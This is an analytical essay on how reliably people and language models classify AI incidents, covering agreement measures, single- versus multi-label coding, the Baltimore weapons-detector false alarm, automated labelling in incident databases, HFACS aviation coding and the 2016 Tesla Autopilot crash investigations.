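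Wang and colleagues' results only partly fit the idea that coders agree more about visible events than about mental states. They told coders to rely on observable evidence in the reports and not to infer intentions or mental states. This may be why agreement was high even for modes that concern what users knew, since coders could look for evidence such as a chatbot falsely claiming to be a therapist. But the kappa for "no effective repair" was only 0.79, even though it sounds like a visible event.

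How long a failure takes to unfold may affect agreement more. Wang and colleagues group their failure modes by stage, and the average kappa falls from 0.89 for failures during an interaction to 0.85 for failures to recover from an error and 0.81 for failures that develop over time. Coders need more history to judge the later stages, and news reports often leave it out. Most modes have so few cases that this pattern is only suggestive.

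Coders can also disagree about events that are plainly visible. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies what organisations did after an incident, such as opening an investigation or going to court. Two annotators independently labelled 300 records and could give each one several labels. They shared 931 of the 1,417 labels that at least one of them used. Agreement on presence, pooled across all the categories, was therefore:

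(2 × 931) / (2 × 931 + 486) = 0.79

That is respectable, but about a third of the labels came from only one annotator, even though most of these responses are public acts that annotators can label without guessing anyone's state of mind.

The published figures don't support the final explanation, that people agree more when they helped write the codebook. Jiao and colleagues' coders came from the team that developed the codebook but had the lowest agreement on failure modes, so belonging to the team doesn't guarantee high agreement. Bajaj's outsider, by contrast, agreed perfectly with the author. But these studies differ in almost everything else, including how many labels each incident could receive, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of authorship.

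Agreement also depends on how researchers put the question. Two members of De Miguel Velázquez's team judged whether a language model had correctly identified the work tasks involved in an incident, and their kappa was 0.89. Both were checking the same proposed answer, which is probably easier than choosing one from a long list.

None of the five studies had both the people who wrote the codebook and a group of newly trained outsiders code the same large set of incidents. Recruiting enough people to do this seems feasible, since a working group made more than 1,000 annotations for *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), though on just 39 incidents over nine rounds. The group was annotating to find and fix problems in its categories, so its members were helping to write the definitions as they applied them.

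## What happens when one incident fits several categories

Coders can agree on every fact of an incident and still label it differently, because several categories may describe it correctly. The codebook must therefore specify whether coders choose one label or record every label that fits. Choosing one makes the category totals add up to the number of incidents but leaves contributing failures uncounted. Recording every label keeps more information about each incident, but some coders will apply labels more readily than others.

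### The bag of chips

On October 20, 2025, armed police handcuffed a student outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after weapons-detection software mistook his bag of Doritos for a gun. Jiao and colleagues counted this as a robustness failure. They also noted that no human had to confirm the alert, but they did not count that.

In fact, people did review the alert, and they rejected it. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline eight days after the incident.

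| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert, the company behind the detector, sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Maryland's Inspector General for Education later investigated why the incident continued after the cancellation. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the investigators found that people who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. They also found weaknesses in the school's procedures that let cancelled alerts reach the police as possible live threats. Four students sued in November 2026, alleging that the principal failed to acknowledge the cancellation and sent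 the officer a screenshot of the original footage.

The incident could be classified as a system error because the software mistook a snack for a gun, which it rated 90% probable, according to the lawsuit. The inspector general attributed the alert to the student's hand movements and the object's position and reflections. But Omnilert said the system had responded as designed, though it called the alert a "false positive" in the same statement, quoted by Government Technology.

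Omnilert has a point, because the design depends on people rejecting most of what the software flags. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring operation filtered out 96% of flagged objects, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required a call. Not all the others were mistakes, since some were replica weapons or things worth a closer look. Still, a coder could reasonably treat one more false alarm as normal operation and place the failure later.

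The principal's response could be classified as overreliance because she acted on an alert that her colleagues had cancelled eleven minutes earlier. She only needed to check whether it still stood. However, a coder who accepts the inspector general's account of the phone display might blame the display instead. The overreliance label fits the police less well, since they were responding to a report from school staff. It does not fit the safety managers, who checked the alert and judged it correctly.

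Unpreparedness also has good support. The inspector general recommended new notification procedures and more staff training. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the lawsuit goes further, accusing school officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, because the Baltimore Banner describes a procedure in which trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Other school staff receive alerts just for awareness. The procedure worked until someone outside it called for help. Coders will answer differently depending on whether they ask if the school had a procedure or if that procedure could contain a false alarm.

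The false alarm, the principal's report and the gap in the procedure were probably all necessary for the police to come, so all three labels are defensible and none rules out the others.

### One label per incident

Primary-cause coding gives each incident exactly one failure mode. Jiao and colleagues' rule is to choose the failure closest to the harm, but applying it to the full timeline points to a different label from the one they chose. The false alarm came 19 minutes before the police arrived, and staff had cancelled it. The principal's report was closer to the harm, and "inadequate oversight" seems to be the published category that fits it best.

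Jiao and colleagues seem to partly agree. They call the model's error "ordinary", blame the escalation procedure for the severity of the outcome, and use the case to argue that schools should assess such systems before deploying them. But they count the case in their totals as one of 128 robustness failures.

Primary-cause coding has the advantage of counting each incident only once, however many labels a coder might think apply. The four families of failure modes contain 779, 297, 196 and 59 incidents, which add up to the 1,331 in the corpus, so readers can compare their shares directly.

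The drawback is clearest in the largest family, which covers failures in how people and organisations deploy and use AI. Three of its four failure modes are contextual norms violation (398 incidents), governance or regulatory noncompliance (227), and overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design (146). That leaves very little for inadequate oversight:

398 + 227 + 146 = 771

779 − 771 = 8

Coders chose inadequate oversight as the primary failure in eight incidents, or 0.6% of the corpus. They chose a different primary failure in the other 99.4%, but oversight may have been inadequate in some of those incidents too. The paper lists a missing safeguard as a contributing failure in two of its three worked examples, the weapons detector and the Character.AI chatbot.

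If inadequate oversight contributed to just one in twenty of the remaining 1,323 incidents, its total would be about 74 instead of 8. That rate is hypothetical, and nobody can work out the real one from the dataset's coding fields because they don't record contributing failures. Jiao and colleagues warn that their counts show only the most proximal failure, but leaving out contributing failures probably affects some categories more than others. A gap in training or procedures usually exists before the mistake it allows, so a rule that favours the failure nearest the harm will tend to undercount unpreparedness.

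### Every label that fits

Wang and colleagues used multi-label coding, in which coders assign every failure mode that the sources support. Their 695 incidents received 1,142 labels, or about 1.6 each. If the weapons detector counted as an agent, a coder could assign "intervention or handoff failure" because the cancellation failed to stop the response, and still record other failures.

Category totals are harder to use when one incident can count toward several of them. Wang and colleagues found boundary violations in 261 incidents and unclear provenance in 224. The number of incidents with at least one of these problems could be anything from 261, if every provenance case was also a boundary violation, to 485, if no incident had both. A reader needs the individual records to find the exact number.

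Overlapping definitions can also lead coders to give a single breakdown two labels. While developing their codebook, Wang and colleagues merged failure modes that described the same breakdown from different perspectives. For example, in one group of incidents, users could not tell what an agent was able to access. The researchers merged this group into boundary violation because in both cases the agent went beyond what users thought they had delegated.

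Another risk is that coders label details that have little to do with the incident. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had a language model label what organisations did after AI incidents. One news report was about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the killer of two of his sons. The model gave the record a label for restricting an AI system, but the restriction mentioned in the article was Apple's suspension of its own news summary tool in the UK. A coder limited to one label would probably have chosen something more central.

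### Comparing sets of labels

Multi-label coding needs a way to score partial agreement. Suppose coder A gives the weapons-detector case two labels, {overreliance, unpreparedness}, and coder B gives it one, {overreliance}. If only identical sets count as agreement, the coders score zero, the same as if they had no labels in common.

Scoring each category as a separate yes-or-no decision has the opposite problem, because it inflates agreement by counting categories that clearly don't apply. If the available labels are overreliance, inconsistency and unpreparedness, A and B agree on two of three decisions, or 0.67. With 32 categories, they would agree on 31 of 32, or 0.97. Easy rejections inflated agreement on the HFACS nanocodes in the same way.

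The Jaccard index avoids this by ignoring categories that neither coder used. It divides the number of labels the coders share by the number of different labels they used between them:

J = shared labels / all labels used by either coder = 1 / 2 = 0.50

MASI, short for Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items, makes a further distinction. The computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau devised it for language annotation, where coders also assign sets. It multiplies the Jaccard index by a second number, M:

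MASI = J × M

M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Here A's set contains B's, so:

MASI = 0.50 × 2/3 = 0.33

MASI distance = 1 − 0.33 = 0.67

The reasoning is that B left something out but did not propose a rival explanation. If B had chosen {overreliance, inconsistency}, Jaccard would fall to 0.33 and MASI to 0.11. The penalties of 2/3 and 1/3 are conventions, so a MASI score lacks the natural meaning of a percentage.

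Unlike these two measures, kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement, but they require more than one incident, so suppose the same coders also label three others.

| Incident | Coder A | Coder B | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overreliance, unpreparedness | Overreliance | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Overreliance | Overreliance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Unpreparedness | Unpreparedness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
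| 4 | Overreliance, unpreparedness | Overreliance, unpreparedness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.88** | **0.83** |

Cohen's kappa works here if the researcher calculates it separately for each label. A and B agree on overreliance every time, so its kappa is 1.00. For unpreparedness, they agree on three incidents out of four. A uses the label for three incidents and B for two, which gives:

Pe = (0.75 × 0.50) + (0.25 × 0.50) = 0.50

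κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

Krippendorff's alpha can instead produce one figure for the whole scheme. The observed disagreement, Do, is the average distance between the two coders' sets for the same incident. The expected disagreement, De, is the average distance between any two of the eight sets in the table, regardless of which incident they describe. With Jaccard distance (1 − J), Do is 0.125 and De is 0.482, so alpha is 1 − 0.125 / 0.482, or 0.74. With MASI distance, Do is 0.167 and De is 0.571, so alpha is 0.71. If any difference between two sets counts as full disagreement, alpha is 0.67.

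Depending on the distance function, the same eight answers therefore produce an alpha between 0.67 and 0.74. This range matters because 0.67 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, so researchers should choose the distance function before they see the results, and report it. A separate kappa for each label is more useful for improving the codebook. In this example, it shows that the coders had difficulty only with unpreparedness, which is not visible in any of the combined figures.

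### Thirty-two labels

In a study by Popchanovska and colleagues, two annotators labelled the responses to AI incidents in 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 categories for each record. A language model, GPT-5-mini, had already labelled the same records under the same instructions, but the annotators did not see its answers.

| Measure | Two annotators | Model and annotator 1 | Model and annotator 2 |
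|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in common | 931 of 1,417 | 941 of 1,242 | 1,059 of 1,306 |
| Jaccard, all labels pooled | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Records with identical sets | 27% | 48% | 55% |
| Kappa, pooled across categories | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The annotators' level of agreement depends heavily on the measure. Each made 9,600 yes-or-no decisions (300 records times 32 categories), and they agreed on all but 486, or about 95%. But they chose exactly the same labels for only 81 of the 300 records.

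Some of the disagreement arose because annotator 2 assigned more labels than annotator 1 (1,265 versus 1,083). Even if annotator 2 had included all of annotator 1's labels, their Jaccard index could not have been higher than 1,083 / 1,265, or 0.86. The difference of 182 labels made at least 37% of the 486 mismatches unavoidable.

Agreement also varied widely between categories. Kappa was 0.91 for interventions by courts and law enforcement and 0.92 for market and commercial restrictions, but only 0.55 for societal impact assessment. The lowest value, 0.17, was for protections against conflicts of interest, but only ten records received that label from either annotator, and only one received it from both. The perfect score for environmental impact management is also based on ten records.

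Kappa was middling for three categories with similar names (0.70 for "access management", 0.71 for "system and feature restrictions" and 0.67 for "usage and access limitations"). Popchanovska and colleagues have rules for telling these apart. For instance, removing a feature belongs under system restrictions, while pausing a system in one country belongs under usage limitations. But the annotators and the model saw only the category names, not the rules or definitions, so the study measures how consistently people read 32 names. Agreement might have been better with the full codebook.

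The model overlapped more with each annotator than they did with each other. Its labels were also rarely eccentric. It assigned 1,100, of which 941 matched annotator 1 and 1,059 matched annotator 2. At least 900 must have matched both:

941 + 1,059 − 1,100 = 900

The two annotators had only 931 labels in common, so the model found at least 97% of them. At most 31 of its labels matched neither annotator's. This is decent evidence that the model's totals resemble those a person would produce from the same material.

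This agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct. Where the annotators disagreed, nobody established who was right, so agreeing with one of them is little evidence that a label is correct. All three also worked from lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the news articles. If it missed a lawsuit, the annotators could not have noticed. And because most of the responses were public acts, the results provide little evidence about whether a person or a model can recognise overreliance, which often depends on what somebody failed to do.

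### Can categories be exclusive and still informative?

Sidhu and colleagues list overlap between categories among the open problems in AI incident governance. They ask whether a taxonomy can cover every incident and place each in only one category without becoming too coarse to be useful.

Classifiers probably can't limit each incident to one failure mode, at least if the aim is to record everything that went wrong. Several failures can occur in one incident, however carefully the categories are defined. Broader categories don't necessarily help. If a taxonomy had only "technical failure" and "human failure", both labels would still be correct for the weapons-detector case.

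Treating each combination of failures as its own category would make the categories mutually exclusive without losing information. But twelve failure modes can form 4,095 combinations (2¹² − 1), almost six for every incident in Wang and colleagues' corpus. Most would be empty, and coders would still disagree about which combination applied.

A more practical approach is to give coders ordered decision rules for which failure takes priority, so that the question has only one answer. In the weapons-detector case, coders who had to choose the earliest failure would pick the false alarm, while those who had to choose the failure nearest the harm would pick the principal's report, provided they knew about it. Under Ranganathan and colleagues' rule, coders take the first cause in the incident summary, so the choice would depend on whoever wrote the summary. Coders could reach high agreement under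 each rule, but the category totals would differ between rules.

Rules are less arbitrary when they settle which category a single fact belongs to. Popchanovska and colleagues separate court action from regulatory action according to which institution acted. If a company shuts a system down and later restores it, they label the two events separately. These rules reduce confusion without discarding information, whereas a priority rule for failure modes requires coders to ignore failures they have correctly identified.

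Another option is to code separate questions on separate dimensions. Wang and colleagues coded an agent's autonomy separately from its failure modes. They found that 54 of the 60 "no timely intervention" cases involved high autonomy, compared with 5 of the 54 cases of emotional and cognitive dependency. If "high autonomy" had been a thirteenth failure mode in a scheme that allowed one label per incident, coders would have had to choose between it and the other twelve, which would have hidden the pattern.

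The three working labels could also become separate questions, with coders answering yes, no or unknown to overreliance, inconsistency and unpreparedness for each incident. The weapons detector case shows that they also need a fourth question, whether the system made an error, because a single false alarm is an error but not evidence of inconsistency.

Multi-label coding can also require a yes or no for every category, so that coders have to consider each one. When they only tick the labels that apply, an empty box could mean that they rejected the label or that they never thought about it. Jolene Smyth, Don Dillman and colleagues found in 2006 that survey respondents endorsed more options when they had to answer yes or no to each than when they ticked all that applied. Coders might behave similarly, and the format could narrow the gap between those who apply many labels and those who apply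 few. Requiring yes-or-no answers would take longer, and it would not settle whether the principal overrelied on the alert.

Coders could also record one primary failure and any number of contributing ones. Jiao and colleagues already do this in prose for their three worked examples, so they would need little more than an extra column in the dataset. The counts of primary failures would add up to the number of incidents, and readers could still see how often inadequate oversight played a part.

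The extra column would also help explain disagreements. Suppose one coder records system error as the primary failure in the weapons-detector case and unpreparedness as a contributing one, while another does the reverse. Their primary codes don't match, but the Jaccard index for their full sets is 1 because they disagree only about which failure mattered more. Under primary-cause coding, this looks the same as a disagreement about the facts.

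Coders would still need a rule for what counts as contributing. They could include a failure only if the harm would probably not have happened without it. In the weapons-detector case, the false alarm, the principal's report and the gap in the procedure all pass this test, so it would not shorten the list. Shappell and Wiegmann's objection to choosing a primary cause also still applies, and journalists and policymakers may quote only the primary totals. Researchers could reduce that risk by publishing the two counts side by side. Anyone who reads that inadequate oversight was the primary failure in eight incidents would then also see how many others it contributed to.

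## Whether language models make classification more reliable

Recording contributing failures, or answering yes or no for every category, takes more time per incident, and human coders were already falling behind. CSET's annotators covered nearly 300 incidents in two years. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now covers 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* At CSET's pace, annotating that many would take more than ten years. A language model can classify them all without the need to recruit or train coders, and can reclassify them whenever the taxonomy is revised. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, gave the growing number of incidents and the chance to apply new taxonomies to old ones as the main reasons for building the tool behind the tracker.

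The OECD similarly uses a language model to write each event's title and summary and to fill in details such as the type of harm and its severity, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

The better models give the same label to the same incident most of the time. It is much less clear how often the labels are right, because few people have compared them with careful human coding.

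### The automatic labels in the AI Incident Database

Mylius's tool sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The first time, the model read all the reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms and then assigned the MIT taxonomy's codes for cause, domain and subdomain. The second time, the model rated the severity of ten kinds of harm. It received only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stored a short justification for every label so people could look into errors.

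Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A company called Arcola AI now runs the pipeline.

The most detailed comparison of models with human coders is a pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents under five taxonomies, following the same instructions as eight models. The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on labels, which the team compared with the models' answers.

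The reviewers often disagreed at first. The team measured this with quadratic weighted kappa, which suits ordered scales because a rating two levels away counts as four times the disagreement of a rating one level away:

Weighted κ = 1 − (average squared distance between ratings / average squared distance expected by chance)

The reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. Several models matched the consensus on severity better than the reviewers had matched each other, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and propose clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the reviewers' agreement score on all five taxonomies.

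This evidence is encouraging but weak. The team improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it used for the final scores, and for most of the taxonomies a single incident changes the exact-match rate by ten percentage points. The team plans a larger study that will hold some incidents back for testing.

Comparing a model's agreement with the consensus label to two reviewers' agreement with each other also favours the model, because a consensus label is usually more accurate than one reviewer's first answer. Suppose two reviewers and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the reviewers' consensus is right 95% of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent. The model would agree with the consensus 77% of the time, while the reviewers' first answers would agree only 68% of the time, even though the model is no more accurate than either reviewer.

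Agreement between the reviewers = (0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.68

Agreement between the model and the consensus = (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.77

The model beats the human baseline even though it is no better than either reviewer. It would be fairer to compare the model with each reviewer's first answers, as Popchanovska and colleagues did with their two annotators.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative states on a page of charts from the tracker that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and it promises an article. On the tracker's main page, however, the Initiative states that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. Both statements could be true if the first refers to the pilot, but the pilot's ten incidents provide little evidence about the labels on 1,600.

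### Counts that fell while the database grew

The AI Incident Database displays MIT labels on its site, and its totals have changed in a way that new incidents can't explain. The table compares the database's page from May 2025 with the one from July 2026.

| Label | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled incidents | 869 | 988 |
| AI system safety, failures, and limitations | 270 | 261 |
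| Malicious actors and misuse | 157 | 283 |
| Human-computer interaction plus socioeconomic and environmental harms | 80 | 40 |
| Main cause: AI | 490 | 699 |
| Main cause: human | 375 | 281 |
| Before deployment | 31 | 22 |

The site lists totals for only the five largest domains. The row for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms is the overall total minus those five, assuming every incident has one domain.

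None of these totals could have fallen if the database had only added labels. At least 94 of the original 869 incidents labelled "human", more than a tenth, must have lost that label. The site has no explanation of whether the software relabelled them or they dropped out of the labelled set. Relabelling seems more likely, because Mylius described the tool in April 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, and the tracker was using that model by June 2026.

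Most of the apparent shift from human to AI causes between the 2025 and 2026 copies comes from changes to the older incidents' labels. Humans were the main cause of 43% of labelled incidents in the 2025 copy and 28% in the 2026 copy. Even if AI had caused all 119 additional incidents, the human share would have fallen only to 38%.

Overreliance is also affected, because the MIT taxonomy places it under human-computer interaction, a category that can have at most 40 incidents in the 2026 copy, compared with a possible 80 the year before. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and new instructions, so the totals will probably change again. Researchers can avoid mistaking these changes for a trend by comparing only labels from the same version of the pipeline.

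### Three models vote on overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from the AIID and asked whether each incident was an example of overreliance. They counted an incident only if all three models answered yes, which happened for 147 (11%). This is far more than the MIT labels allow, partly because the MIT pipeline chooses one domain per incident, while these models could answer yes whatever else had gone wrong.

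The prompt defined overreliance broadly. It covered people who trusted an AI system without adequate verification, followed its advice blindly, stopped paying attention, or failed to intervene when they should have. It also covered harm resulting from a lack of human supervision, and decisions that needed human judgement but were left entirely to AI. Some of those cases would count as unpreparedness under the definitions used here, for example if an organisation never assigned anyone to supervise the system.

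The prompt excluded plain technical errors, privacy violations and deliberate misuse. It also excluded scams that used AI to deceive the victim, such as phone calls with a cloned voice, because the victim had not chosen to rely on AI. Biased outputs counted only if people had failed to verify them.

To check the labels, one of the researchers coded 100 incidents without seeing the models' votes. The paper reports accuracy of 0.78, a kappa of 0.53, and a positive rate of 37% for both the researcher and the models. Precision (the share of the models' positive labels that the researcher agreed with) and recall (the share of the researcher's positives that the models also labeled positive) were both 0.703. These figures imply that the researcher and the models agreed on 26 positives and 52 negatives, and that each labeled 11 incidents positive that the other labeled negative.

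| | Researcher says yes | Researcher says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models say yes | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| At least one model says no | 11 | 52 | 63 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The table conflicts with the paper's description of the sample. Ibrahim and colleagues write that they drew 50 incidents the models had unanimously labelled as overreliance and 50 the models had not, so the models' positive rate should be 50%, not 37%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

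Either way, the sample contains a much higher share of positive labels than the database, so its recall can't be applied to all 1,339 incidents. A rough correction is possible if the incidents in each row of the table are typical of that group:

True positives among the 147 = 147 × 26/37 ≈ 103

Missed cases among the other 1,192 = 1,192 × 11/63 ≈ 208

The researcher would then have found about 311 cases of overreliance in the whole database, of which the models found only a third. Kappa would fall to about 0.35. The 95% interval for the number of missed cases is wide, roughly 120 to 340, but even 120 missed cases would make 147 a serious undercount. The unanimity rule tends to produce undercounts because a single "no" rejects an incident.

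Nobody knows how well a second person would have agreed with the researcher, so a kappa of 0.53 could reflect weak models, a vague definition or unusual judgments by the researcher. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe broad trends. They recommend more human raters and a larger sample before anyone compares rates between categories or tests for changes at particular times.

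### Twenty security categories

A larger study shows how much the quality of automatic labels can vary between categories. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranking of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), two members of the group behind the list, compared experts' rankings with a collection of 6,639 incidents. Three models, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each assigned every incident to one of 20 categories or marked it "out of scope".

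In human checks of 323 labels, precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model. It was 13% for weaknesses in vector and embedding systems, which applications use to find relevant text. The models confused these weaknesses with data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data. Precision was 31% for the exposure of hidden instructions, which the models confused with prompt injection. Attackers often expose a system's instructions to write a better injection, so many incidents involve both.

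Three other categories overlapped so much that people also had trouble with them. For example, a deepfake video that spreads political lies is misinformation, a use of AI as a weapon, and possibly a way around safety filters built for text.

The labels for AI harms are the least certain. Only 342 of the incidents came from AIAAIC, which records AI harms. The rest came from databases of software vulnerabilities, as did all 323 labels that people checked. Because nobody measured the accuracy of the AI harm labels, Lambros and Wilson's statistical model starts by assuming that half of them are correct, with wide uncertainty.

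One of the project's authors also reviewed 1,200 incidents, choosing a label before seeing the models' votes and then making a final decision. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the reviewer overrode the consensus in the final decision in only 553 cases (46%). If the 75% covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least about 350 times. The reviewer may have noticed missed details after seeing the votes, or may simply have been persuaded by them. A second reviewer who never saw the votes could help settle this.

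Lambros and Wilson also give conflicting accounts of incidents that fit no category. They report that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope, but write elsewhere that the classifier behind the ranking never used that label, even though about 38% of the reviewed incidents should have received it. If the second account is right, the classifier put many incidents in categories where they didn't belong.

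### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity. Ibrahim and colleagues set their models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the answers and makes a count easier to reproduce, but doesn't make it more accurate.

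Agreement between several models is better evidence, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will be unanimous on 52% of incidents:

0.80³ + 0.20³ = 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52

Suppose three models each sort incidents into two categories with 80% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They will all agree on 52% of incidents, and their unanimous answers will be right 98% of the time (0.512 / 0.52). If they always make the same mistakes, agreement will rise to 100%, but only 80% of their unanimous answers will be right.

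Different language models make some of the same errors. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used test, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them.

Shared training is a likely reason that language models make the same mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so they can learn the same habits, such as blaming "the AI" when a journalist does. Developers also use one model to train another. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2025), GPT-5 wrote practice accident reports for a Llama model, and a smaller GPT-5 model graded the Llama model's reasoning. If the GPT-5 models misapplied a category, the Llama model could learn the same error, and their agreement in a later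 vote would look like independent confirmation.

Models also work from the same incident description, so, like human coders, they can all miss a fact that it omits. Even unanimous labels were open to dispute in Ibrahim and colleagues' sample, where the researcher rejected 11 of the 37 incidents that all three models had labelled as overreliance. Some of those rejections may have been the researcher's mistakes.

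Measuring accuracy requires a trusted set of answers, and the choice of answers can change which model looks best. *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025), a study of road crash reports, found that the specialised model with the highest measured accuracy (83%) had the lowest agreement with human experts, with a kappa of 0.41. Another model reached 0.67.

### Models that use HFACS

Aviation is a harder test, because investigators have described the accidents in detail and experts have coded many of them. Ahmadi and colleagues tested nine models on general aviation accidents, using ten categories from the two lower tiers of HFACS. The models had to choose every category that applied.

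| Model | Exactly the right set | At least one right category | Share of chosen categories that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 74% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after special training | 18% | 88% | 52% |

Finding at least one right category is a very easy standard, since a model that always chose all ten would meet it for every accident that had a code. GPT-5-mini tended to choose too many. It found about 84% of the correct categories, but nearly two-thirds of the ones it chose were wrong. An exact match is hard for people too. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators, who had 32 categories to choose from, assigned identical sets to only 27% of records. Ahmadi and colleagues call the task manageable for human experts, but didn't have any experts classify the same accidents.

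Other researchers report much better results. The iHuman Lab's *Human Factor Analysis of Helicopter Accidents using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test on 215 fatal helicopter accidents. The best method, which had the model explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack when one failed, scored above 0.9 on F1. F1 combines precision and recall and is calculated the same way as agreement on presence. *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o outperformed human experts at inferring certain errors when its prompt led it through HFACS step by step.

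These results don't necessarily contradict those of Ahmadi and colleagues. A model can do well on most individual categories and still rarely get the whole set right. If it made ten independent yes-or-no decisions, each with 90% accuracy, it would get all ten right for only about 35% of accidents (0.90¹⁰). The prompts, accidents and models also differed. All the models tested are now at least a generation old. Current ones would probably score higher, but they would still depend on what the investigator wrote down.

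The helicopter models scored close to 0.99 on skill-based errors but had trouble with communication failures and routine violations. Ergai's workshop graduates showed nearly the opposite pattern, agreeing much less about skill-based errors than about communication failures or routine violations. The tasks may explain the difference, since the graduates sorted single sentences and the models were given whole accident narratives. A communication failure is easy to label once somebody has written it down as a cause, but much harder to notice in a long account of a crash.

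## How the choice of categories changes what gets fixed

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. One US agency found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that the car's design had let him, so it asked carmakers to change their systems. Another agency looked for a defect, identified none, and closed its investigation without a recall. Almost seven years later, after the second agency had reviewed hundreds of other Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars.

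### One crash, three investigations

Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set speed, but Tesla had not designed it to recognise traffic crossing the road. The driver was responsible for watching for that. He had up to ten seconds to see the truck, but he did not brake or steer.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) lists the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation" as probable causes of the crash. The board also found that the design of Tesla's Autopilot had contributed to the overreliance. Drivers could use the system on roads that the manual advised against. The car monitored their engagement by sensing their hands on the wheel, which is a poor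 guide to where they are looking. On this trip, it had gone almost six minutes without detecting any hands.

The board asked six carmakers to stop their systems from working in conditions they weren't designed for, and to find better ways of telling whether a driver was paying attention. It also proposed a technical fix for the truck driver's mistake, repeating an earlier recommendation that all new vehicles be equipped to broadcast their position and speed to one another. It didn't recommend more training or stricter policing of drivers.

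Primary-cause coding would have recorded only the two probable causes and left out the design, the contributing factor that the requests to carmakers address. An analyst using it would have had little reason to expect those requests.

Even the overreliance finding was partly a guess about the driver's state of mind. NTSB investigators inferred it from how he had used Autopilot. But they also concluded that they "could not determine from the available evidence the reason for his inattention", which is hard to reconcile with a probable cause that gives overreliance as the reason. They had the car's data and about fourteen months to investigate, far more than anyone has when classifying an incident from a news story.

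The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can force a recall only if it establishes a safety defect or a breach of a federal standard. It opened its investigation to find out whether the emergency braking or Autopilot "may not function as designed". NHTSA (2017) concluded that both had worked as designed. Emergency brakes across the industry were built for rear-end collisions, and Autopilot required the driver's full attention.

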